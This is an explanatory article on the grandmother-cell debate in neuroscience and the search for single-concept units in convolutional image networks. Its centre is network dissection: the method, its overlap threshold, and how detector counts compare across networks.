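# Network dissection and the search for grandmother cells in convolutional networks

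## What is a grandmother cell, and what would count as one in an artificial network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one familiar thing, such as a particular person's grandmother, and for nothing else. If brains contained such cells, an observer could tell what someone was looking at by checking one neuron at a time. The rival view is that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many neurons, none of which stands for her individually. Neuroscientists have argued about this since the late 1960s. From 2012 on, researchers also asked the question about artificial neural networks, mainly convolutional networks. These are programs that learn to recognise the contents of photographs, usually from many labelled examples. Some parts of these networks respond strongly to faces or to dogs, and researchers can count such parts with network dissection,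 a method from 2017. Whether any of them is a grandmother cell depends a good deal on how one defines the term.

### From gnostic neurons to Jennifer Aniston

In 1967, before the name "grandmother cell" existed, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, single cells that each respond to something as complex as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. The neuroscientist Charles Gross reconstructs Konorski's reasoning in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific shapes, and that their responses depend less on where in the eye the shape falls. Konorski extended this hierarchy to cells that respond to whole objects. He also knew that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway, have trouble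 telling objects apart, and that some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise faces in particular.

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in about 1969. A fictional neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she is shown. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel, who afterward still knows what a mother is but can't remember his own. Akakhievitch then turns to grandmother cells. In the joke, thousands of cells represent one person, so the objection that losing a single neuron would erase a grandmother doesn't apply to the original idea. The surgeon also tests the cells by removing them, which gives stronger evidence than watching them fire.

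Gross's laboratory soon found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fire selectively to hands and faces, and for some time these were the best candidates for grandmother cells. Most of them don't meet the strict definition, because even the most selective face cells usually also fire, though more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

Better candidates turned up in people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find the source of their seizures. The team first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, place, animal or object that had set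 off a response. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from "multi-units", which blend several neighbouring neurons. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded reliably to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Only 30 of the 51 were single neurons.

One neuron fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was silent or nearly silent for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in a patient who thought both buildings were the Opera House.

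Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. A half-hour session also covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. If each neuron had exactly one trigger, finding it with fewer than a hundred pictures would be very unlikely, so the neurons they found probably had several. Even if the 80 other pictures were a random sample of everything else the patient knew, a neuron that stayed silent on all 80 could still, at 95 per cent confidence, respond to almost 4 per cent of everything else. The next day, the neuron that had responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

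### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

In a localist representation, one unit stands for one thing, so an observer can tell from that unit alone whether the thing is represented. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, each thing activates a few units and each unit responds to a few things. The table gives invented codes for four objects. Each code lists the activity of units A to D in order, where 0 means silent, 1 means weakly active and 2 means strongly active.

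| Object | Localist (A B C D) | Sparse (A B C D) | Distributed (A B C D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 2 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 | 2 2 1 2 |
| Cat | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 | 2 1 2 1 |
| Bus | 0 0 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 1 2 2 1 |
| Tulip | 0 0 0 2 | 2 0 0 2 | 1 1 1 2 |

Suppose an observer sees only that unit B is strongly active. Under the localist code, the object is the cat. Under the sparse code, it could be the grandmother or the cat, and checking one more unit would show which. Under the distributed code, it could be the grandmother or the bus, and every unit is at least weakly active whatever the object. Four units are too few to show how much the last two codes differ in scale. A 2008 estimate by Quian Quiroga and others suggests that coding in the medial temporal lobe is very sparse, but far from one thing per neuron. By that estimate, a familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons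 there, or some two million in total, and each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 things.

A network can distinguish more objects if the objects share units. With 100 units that are either on or off, it can distinguish 100 objects if one unit is on at a time, 4,950 if exactly two are on, and about 10^30 if any combination is allowed. Overlapping patterns also let a network treat similar things similarly, but they risk interference, because learning about one thing changes connections used for another.

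### A dispute that is partly about words

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in 2009 that the field had dismissed grandmother cells too early. Under his definition, which Roy (2013) quotes in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a grandmother cell is a unit that codes for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others, so one can interpret its output without looking at other units. The unit can still respond to other things. In the interactive activation model, an early model of reading, the letters of "blur" strongly activate the unit for "blur" and partly activate the unit for "blue". On Bowers's account, the "blue" unit responds to "blur" but does not code for it.

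This distinction between responding and coding drew the first criticism. David Plaut and James McClelland work in the tradition that models the mind with distributed networks, and McClelland co-wrote the reading model. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) point out that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest that he means whether knowledge of a thing is stored in the connections of one unit or of many. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, so removing that unit removes the word. But the recordings that Bowers cites measure only activity, and selective activity can arise under either arrangement. Plaut and McClelland also doubt that the recorded neurons are as selective as they look. In one well-known experiment on monkeys, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27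 (and weakly to another), but it might also have responded to faces that were not shown.

Their deeper objection concerns what counts as "one thing". They argue that a representation is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. For example, the letter units of the reading model are localist for letters and distributed for words. A grandmother is an easy case, but a slice of toast eaten once is harder, because the eater recognises it without having seen it before. A localist can assign a unit to toast in general, but that unit responds the same way to every slice, even when the differences between them matter. Assigning a unit to every slice ever eaten does no better, because recognising the next slice then depends on many units at once, which is a distributed code.

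In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers replies that nobody proposed a neuron for each tulip on a table. The theory covers only familiar things that a person can identify. Someone who cannot tell individual tulips apart needs only one unit for tulips in general, and activity across the rest of the visual system can encode the detail. He raises the same objection to a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who found that about 200 neurons in the monkey's brain jointly encode human faces. The monkeys did not know those people, so no version of the theory predicts a dedicated cell for any of them. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the objection to the main body of evidence against the idea. The objection seems right, but it only removes some evidence against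 grandmother cells and does not add any in their favour.

In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) see localist, sparse and distributed codes as regions of one continuum, with no clear boundaries between them in real data. They would rather measure how sparse a code is than argue about what to call it. They also think sparseness varies by brain area, with distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas.

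Much of this dispute is about definition. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers have used "grandmother cell" both for a cell that responds to *my* grandmother and for one that responds to *any* grandmother. In a comment under Bowers's own post, a contributor to a journal issue Bowers had edited objects that a single person is not a category. Whether the Aniston neuron qualifies also depends on the definition. Its response to Kudrow disqualifies it if the "one thing" is Aniston, but not if it is the pair of actresses from *Friends*. Researchers have interpreted the same recordings in opposite ways. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, think that the neurons appear to have the characteristics of grandmother cells, though they add that a distributed code of the input must accompany them.

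A strict, workable definition of a grandmother cell in an artificial network is a unit that responds to every instance of one familiar category and to nothing else. The category may be one person in many photographs or a class such as tulips. Whether knowledge of a familiar thing depends on a few dedicated units is an empirical question that removing units can answer.

### Where to look in a convolutional network

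A photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights, three pixels by three for instance, which the network applies at every position of the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero:

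activation at a position = max(0, bias + sum of weight × input over the patch)

The bias is one more number in the filter. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, it detects the same pattern anywhere in the picture. It produces a grid of values called an activation map. The next layer applies its own filters to all the activation maps from the layer below, so it detects combinations of those patterns, and each position in a later layer draws on a larger patch of the picture. Many networks end with fully connected layers, in which each neuron takes input from everything in the previous layer and produces a single number. Training sets all the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the network's errors.

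A "unit" is one filter of a convolutional layer, together with its map, or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A layer with 256 filters yields 256 numbers at each position, which define a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A localist code represents tulips along a single axis. A distributed code represents them along a direction that combines many axes, so the value of any one unit is a poor guide to whether a tulip is present.

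The last layer cannot help decide between the two. In a standard classifier it has one unit for each category on the training list, and training pushes the "tulip" unit up for photographs labeled "tulip" and down for the rest. Those units are localist by design, like the word units in the reading model. They are also localist only for the categories on the list, so a network with a single "dog" output has no output unit for any particular dog. The hidden units, which come before the last layer, have no assigned meaning. If one of them responds only to tulips, the network learned that arrangement.

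Hidden units are also much easier to study than neurons. A researcher can record all of them at once, show the network a million pictures instead of 87, and repeat the experiment with some of the units switched off.

### What a candidate unit has to pass

The easiest test is whether a unit responds to one recognisable concept. A researcher can look at the photographs that activate the unit most, or, as network dissection does, compare its activation map with the regions that people have labelled with a concept such as "tulip". A unit that passes can be called a concept detector, which is a weaker claim than calling it a grandmother cell.

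Some units will pass by luck, since a layer may have hundreds of them and a list of concepts may run to a thousand. To check for this in neurons, Quian Quiroga and colleagues compared each neuron's score for, say, the Aniston pictures with its scores for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Artificial networks allow two further comparisons. If an untrained network contains as many concept detectors as a trained one, learning did not produce them. If random combinations of units in a trained layer match concepts as well as single units do, the layer may well represent tulips, but its individual units have no special role in representing them.

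A grandmother cell must also respond to nearly every instance of its category and to little else, and a strong average response to the category can hide a failure to do so. For example, in a test with 1,000 categories of 50 photographs each, a unit might respond strongly to 45 of the 50 tulips and to only 1 per cent of the other photographs. That 1 per cent is about 500 photographs, so fewer than one in ten of the unit's strong responses would be to tulips. In a smaller test, with the same 50 tulips and only 50 other photographs, the unit would probably respond strongly to no more than one of the others, so nearly all of its strong responses would be to tulips.

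Finally, the network has to use the unit. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they do much. They argue that a selective neuron might control nothing, like a light that shows what a machine is about to do. Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, recorded while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. A learning program used the recordings to identify each picture's category, and was right 83 per cent of the time. Leaving out 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference, but the program did much worse without 49 broadly tuned neurons, which responded to both categories but preferred one. The program could probably do without the selective neurons because none of them responded to every picture in its category.

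This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters removed the neurons only from a data set, and the monkey may still have relied on neurons that the program could do without. In an artificial network, researchers can test a unit directly by setting its output to zero, running the same network on the same photographs and counting the new mistakes. If there are none, the rest of the network may not use the unit's output, or the unit may have duplicates elsewhere in the layer, which is why Akakhievitch had to remove all 18,000 of Portnoy's cells.

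## What did the first searches for single-concept units find?

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures. They had grandmother neurons in mind, and reasoned that if the experiment worked, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without rewards or instruction. They presented the result at a conference in 2012. Over the next three years, two other groups looked for single-concept units in convolutional networks, and their methods led them to rather different conclusions.

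### A face unit from unlabelled video

The training pictures were single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and about a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 computers. It was an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into the activity of its units and then rebuilds the image from that activity. Training lowered the sum of two quantities:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt image + 0.1 × total activity of all groups of units

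The activity of a group is the square root of the summed squares of its units' outputs. One group with an activity of 2 adds 2 to the training penalty, while four groups with an activity of 1 add 4, although the squares add up to 4 in both cases. The penalty is lower when a few groups respond strongly than when many respond weakly, so the training favoured a sparse code from the start. Each unit also had its own weights and took input from one region of the picture, so the network was not convolutional in the strict sense.

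To look for a face unit, Le and colleagues showed the trained network 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random pictures of other things. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if its activation was above the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. They ran similar tests for cat faces and human bodies.

Picking the best of many units on the test images inflates the score, so the comparisons matter more than the score alone. The most useful comparison is with the same network at its initial random weights, because picking its best unit inflates that score in the same way. Another comparison used no network. It measured how closely each test image resembled each of 100,000 patches from the training pictures, and kept the patch that worked best.

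| Accuracy (per cent) | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best single patch | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best first-layer unit, trained | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best unit, trained | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Training clearly made a difference, and luck doesn't explain the face unit. But for faces, a single well-chosen patch achieves more than half of the trained unit's advantage over always answering "no".

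In another control, Le and colleagues ran a standard face detector over the training pictures, removed every picture in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent for the untrained network. Most of the improvement therefore depended on training on pictures with faces, but some remained without them, though the detector may have missed some faces. The face unit also kept responding when the team shifted, resized or turned the faces, though they tested this on only ten faces at a time.

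None of this makes the unit a grandmother cell, even for faces in general. An accuracy of 81.7 per cent means about 6,800 mistakes in a test with 13,026 faces. If all the mistakes were missed faces, the unit missed about half of them. If all were false alarms, about a third of the images it picked out were not faces. The mistakes were probably a mix of the two, which would not make the unit any more reliable.

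Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with a network of 1.8 billion weights and found a better face unit, with 88.2 per cent accuracy. The best unit in their untrained network reached 64.8 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for guessing. They then trained a network with 11 billion weights and were surprised to find that its best units were less selective. Accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.5 per cent for faces and from 73.0 to 69.4 per cent for cats. They thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis, so the result is only weak evidence that size itself caused the drop, but it does show that adding units and weights didn't automatically bring a network closer to grandmother cells.

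### How many filters does it take to recognise a sofa?

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) mentioned the cat unit as an example of the great interest in reporting single-concept units. They asked whether convolutional networks contain grandmother cells, using a standard close to the strict definition.

They examined AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories. They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes such as bicycles, cats and sofas. They cropped each object out of its photograph, so that a filter couldn't score well by responding to the background, and recorded the strongest response of each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer.

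They scored each filter by its average precision, which depends on the whole ranking of the pictures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show cats, and a researcher sorts all 1,000 from strongest to weakest activation of a filter. At each cat, she calculates what share of the pictures up to that point show cats, then averages those 50 shares. A perfect cat filter puts all 50 cats at the top and scores 1. A filter that puts ten cats at the top and scatters the other 40 evenly through the rest of the list scores only about 0.26, even though its top ten pictures all show cats.

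By this measure, Agrawal and colleagues found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most other classes, even the best filters picked out many wrong pictures well before they had picked out most of the right ones.

They also measured how many filters it takes to recognise each class. They trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each filter's response by a learned weight and adds up the results, and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. Then they trained new classifiers on the top filter, the top two, the top three and so on, and recorded how many filters they needed to reach 50 and 90 per cent of the performance of all 256. The table gives some of the classes.

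| Class | Filters for 50 per cent | Filters for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median class needed 40 filters to reach 90 per cent. These numbers are best read as upper limits, since ranking filters by weight doesn't always find the smallest set that works. But even the easiest class, people, needed 15 filters, so the strong filters for a few classes aren't enough on their own. The experiment also shares a weakness with the monkey study that Thomas and French relied on. It shows how much a new classifier can learn from a set of filters, but the network itself may use them differently.

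The results differed somewhat in the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 neurons. A single neuron reached half of full performance in 7 of the 20 classes, and in 18 after extra training on the PASCAL classes. That isn't very surprising, because this layer comes right before the localist output units. Without the extra training, reaching 90 per cent of full performance still took between 8 and 40 neurons.

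Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the network has a few features like grandmother cells but that most of its code is distributed. Some of their evidence fits a sparse code at least as well. Their lists of the 50 most useful filters for each class overlapped little, although related classes shared more. In a fully distributed code, one would expect the same filters to appear on many lists. (Some sharing was unavoidable, because 20 lists of 50 make 1,000 entries for 256 filters, or about four lists per filter.) Responses were also sparser in the last convolutional layer, where on average about 28 per cent were above zero, than in the first, where 87.5 per cent were. But 28 per cent is still far above the two neurons in a thousand that Quian Quiroga and others estimated for the medial temporal lobe.

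### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Nameable units are easier to look for in a scene classifier than in an object classifier. The parts of a bedroom are mostly things with names, such as beds and lamps, whereas the parts that help a network recognise a dog may be fragments that nobody has a word for. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, therefore examined a network with AlexNet's design trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. It identified the scene correctly half the time. Its training labels were only for whole scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and not for the objects in them. For comparison, they used a network of the same design trained on the ImageNet categories.

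They ran about 200,000 images through both networks and found the ones that activated each unit most. To find which part of an image a unit responded to, they covered a small square of the image, measured how much the unit's activation changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, a unit could in theory draw on a region 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide on average.

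Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 regions that activated a unit most strongly. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the regions that didn't fit it, and classified the theme as one of six types, from simple colours and lines to objects and whole scenes. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that clearly didn't belong, which workers had to mark before submitting.

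A worker looked at a unit's regions and chose a label for them. The unit's score was the share of regions that fitted that label, not the level of agreement between workers. One unit scored 84 per cent for lamps and another 96 per cent for legs. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as having a clear concept if it scored above 75 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the units in each layer did.

In the early layers of both networks, most of the clear concepts were colours and simple patterns, and objects became common only in the later layers. The scene network had more object units than the network trained to classify objects. Zhou's slides *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks* count 151 object units among the 256 in the scene network's last convolutional layer, and 59 of 256 in the object network's. The paper reports that 115 of the scene network's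 units detect no object, which leaves 141 rather than 151. Antonio Torralba, a senior author, told Hardesty (2015), in *System designed to label visual scenes according to type learns to detect specific objects*, that the other units either detected objects poorly or did something the team couldn't identify, perhaps responding to "pieces that we don't know how to name".

A network trained to classify scenes can learn to detect beds without being told what a bed is, because training changes the weights in whatever way reduces mistakes about scenes. Nearly every photograph of a bedroom contains a bed, and a convolutional filter can detect it wherever it stands. A filter that responds to beds gives the later layers good evidence for "bedroom" and against "street", so training strengthens it. A lamp filter is useful in the same way for several kinds of room. A template for a whole bedroom wouldn't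 reduce mistakes much, because the furniture stands in a different place in every photograph.

Zhou and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for this explanation. For the first, they removed objects from photographs one at a time, each time taking the one that mattered least to the network's answer, until the network got the scene wrong. The simplified bedrooms the network still recognised contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases, a wall in 28 per cent and a window in 21 per cent. This shows that the network needs the bed in the picture, but not that it relies on any particular bed unit.

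They also asked whether the network had simply learned the most common objects. In 8,220 photographs with every object labelled, they counted how often each kind of object appeared and how many scene categories it was the most informative object for. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common it was, and 0.84 with how often it was the most informative. Usefulness for the task therefore predicts the number of units much better than frequency does, though a correlation can't prove the cause.

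These units also illustrate Plaut and McClelland's point that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. Zhou and colleagues describe a scene as a combination of objects that also appear in other scenes, so a lamp unit may be localist for lamps but is one part of a distributed code for bedrooms.

Even for lamps, no single unit covered the category. The scene network had six lamp units, each for a particular type of lamp. It also had nine units for people at different sizes or doing different things, and 15 for buildings. The object network had 15 for dogs. Unlike the mother cells in Lettvin's joke, a unit for one type of lamp will miss most other lamps. Splitting a category among several units in this way may be one reason Agrawal and colleagues needed so many filters for most classes.

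### What the strongest responses leave out

A unit's top 60 images are only 0.03 per cent of the 200,000 images. A unit whose top 60 regions all show lamps could fail to respond to most other lamps, and it could respond almost as strongly to thousands of things that aren't lamps. Agrawal and colleagues had already made this objection to earlier work that judged filters by the images that activated them most, and it also applies to the workers' ratings. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) later found a unit with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 images that missed about 95 per cent of the monarchs in the collection.

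The ratings also lacked the control that made the face unit convincing. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask workers to label the units of an untrained network, and people asked for a common theme may well find one. They also didn't test random combinations of units, which Christian Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 to be no less meaningful than single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later tested that claim in *Network Dissection* (2017).

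Running such controls with human raters would have been slow and expensive. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 units, so judging 60 regions per unit means judging more than 82,000 regions, and each further network, trained or untrained, would require at least as many. By 2016 some networks had over a hundred layers. The raters' labels were also not perfectly reliable. When a second group checked the descriptions of units that had seemed interpretable, they accepted 91 per cent in the last convolutional layer but only 76 per cent in the second. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) cite scale as the reason for replacing the raters with a collection of images in which people had already labelled the concepts, so that a computer could compare any unit with every labelled concept.

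## How does network dissection decide that a unit detects a concept?

Network dissection treats each unit as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs, and gives it the label that best fits the regions where it responds most strongly. Whether the unit qualifies as a "concept detector" depends on which concepts are tested, how strong a response has to be to count, and how much the regions must overlap with the labeled concept.

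### The labelled pictures

Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of labelled pictures into one, which they called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It covers 1,197 concepts of six types.

| Type | Concepts | Average images per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | metal |
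| Texture | 47 | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pink |

The rows add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one type. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, and the other labels mark individual pixels. A program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten examples.

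### From activation maps to labels

For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every Broden picture through the trained network, without changing any weights, and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation.
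4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's active region.
5. For every concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region and the region with that label.
6. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The formula for the overlap is:

IoU = pixels in both the active region and the concept / pixels in at least one of them

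Both numbers are totals over the whole collection, not averages of scores for single pictures. They include only pictures with at least one label of the same type as the concept, because a picture without object labels, for example, gives no evidence about whether a unit detects lamps.

Each unit has its own threshold, set so that the unit is active on about 0.5 per cent of the collection, even if it responds to nothing in particular. That share is measured across the whole collection, so a unit may be active on half of one picture and on none of the next hundred.

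Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different concepts that at least one unit matches, which they call unique detectors. The six lamp units that human raters had found in the scene network would therefore count once. A unit that passes the cut-off for several concepts is labelled only with the one it matches best, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars would look like a detector for just one of them.

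### What an overlap of 0.04 means

Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels in total, a unit is active on 5,000 of them (0.5 per cent), and tulips cover 20,000 (2 per cent). If the unit had nothing to do with tulips, about 100 of its active pixels would fall on tulips by chance. The two regions together would cover 24,900 pixels, so the IoU would be about 0.004.

If the whole active region lay on tulips, the IoU would be 5,000 / 20,000, or 0.25. Even a perfect tulip cell couldn't score higher, because an active region of 5,000 pixels can't cover 20,000 pixels of tulips.

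The unit reaches the cut-off of 0.04 when about 962 of its active pixels lie on tulips, because its active area and the tulip area then cover 24,038 pixels together. At that point, about 19 per cent of its active area lies on tulips, and it covers about 5 per cent of the tulip area. This is nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the unit has some connection with tulips, but it is hard to call it a tulip detector in the everyday sense when most of its active area lies on other things.

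The same cut-off means different things for concepts of different sizes, as the same calculation shows:

| Pixels the concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Active area on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Concept covered at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

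For a small concept, a unit can pass with over 90 per cent of its active area elsewhere. For a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, 81 per cent of the active area has to lie on it. Above 12.5 per cent, no unit can pass at all. (These figures assume that the unit is active on exactly 0.5 per cent of the pictures that count for the concept. The real share varies somewhat.)

A low IoU doesn't prove that a unit is unselective, partly because activation maps in late layers are coarse. In one common network, the last map has 14 by 14 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each position covers a block 16 pixels wide, and an active region can easily extend past the edge of a small object. A unit can also have a low IoU because it responds to only part of an object. If a unit responded to the nose of every dog, it would cover only a small part of the total dog area. Its IoU could be the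 same as that of a unit that covered a few dogs completely and missed the rest, although only the first comes close to the definition of a grandmother cell.

Even a unit with a much higher score can respond to things other than the concept. One of the two best airplane units in GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, has an IoU of 0.144, and Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white oval shapes as well as to jets.

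*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* doesn't derive its cut-off of 0.04, but it reports that other cut-offs change the number of detectors without changing the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for measuring how many concepts a network has learned. Some units will also match a concept by chance, and dissecting an untrained network gives an estimate of how many.

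### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, the team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge units in AlexNet trained on Places, the collection of scene photographs from the earlier study. For each unit, the workers saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the same unit. The workers didn't know which were which, according to Zhou and colleagues' longer version of the paper. The two right-hand columns of the table cover only the units that people had found interpretable.

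| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, workers accepted the automatic labels for 71 per cent of 194 units, or about 138, which is a little over half of the layer's 256 units. They accepted the labels most often for scenes (86 per cent, compared with 81 per cent of the human descriptions) and least often for textures (39 per cent, compared with 96 per cent).

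Many of the failures seem to come from the list of concepts. Broden has too few colours and textures to describe most of the patterns in the first layer. People described one unit in the fourth layer as detecting horizontal lines, while network dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check covers only the strongest responses, so it has the same weakness as the earlier human ratings.

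### Which networks have the most detectors?

The type of concept that units detect changes with depth. Of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, people described 55 as detecting colours or textures. In the fifth layer, they described only 35 of 194 that way, and 114 as detecting objects. Network dissection showed the same trend without human raters, in AlexNet and in the deeper networks.

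Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper networks seem to be more interpretable, but the layers also differ in size, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The ResNet they used has 2,048 units in that layer, compared with 512 in VGG and 256 in AlexNet. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units.

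Width can't explain all of ResNet's lead, because some of its units also match their concepts more closely than VGG's do. ResNet's best train unit has an IoU of 0.293, compared with 0.126 for VGG's, and its best house unit has an IoU of 0.142, compared with 0.070. If trains covered the same area as the active region of ResNet's train unit, an IoU of 0.293 would mean that 45 per cent of that region lay on trains.

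Networks trained on scenes also had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's object categories. Part of this difference may come from Broden, which has many labels for the contents of rooms and streets but few for the animal species in ImageNet. Broden's labels probably don't explain all of it, because human raters, who could use any words they liked, had also found far more object units in the scene network.

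The team also dissected networks trained without human labels. Some had learned to restore the colours of a black-and-white photograph, to put the pieces of a picture back in order, or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks contained many texture detectors but few object detectors, far fewer than networks trained on labelled scenes or objects. The colour-restoring network had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. The sound network had a unit for cars and another for heads, both useful for predicting sound.

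A ResNet trained to caption photographs, however, developed many object detectors. These results fit the earlier finding that the number of units that detect an object depends on how much the object helps with the task.

Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 pictures each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs. Three more copies of AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, ended up with similar numbers of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors without hurting accuracy, which rose slightly from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

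The concept a unit detects can also change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their label and 117 got a new one. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In 96 of the 117 cases, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour, so retraining mostly seems to have reused the patterns a unit already responded to.

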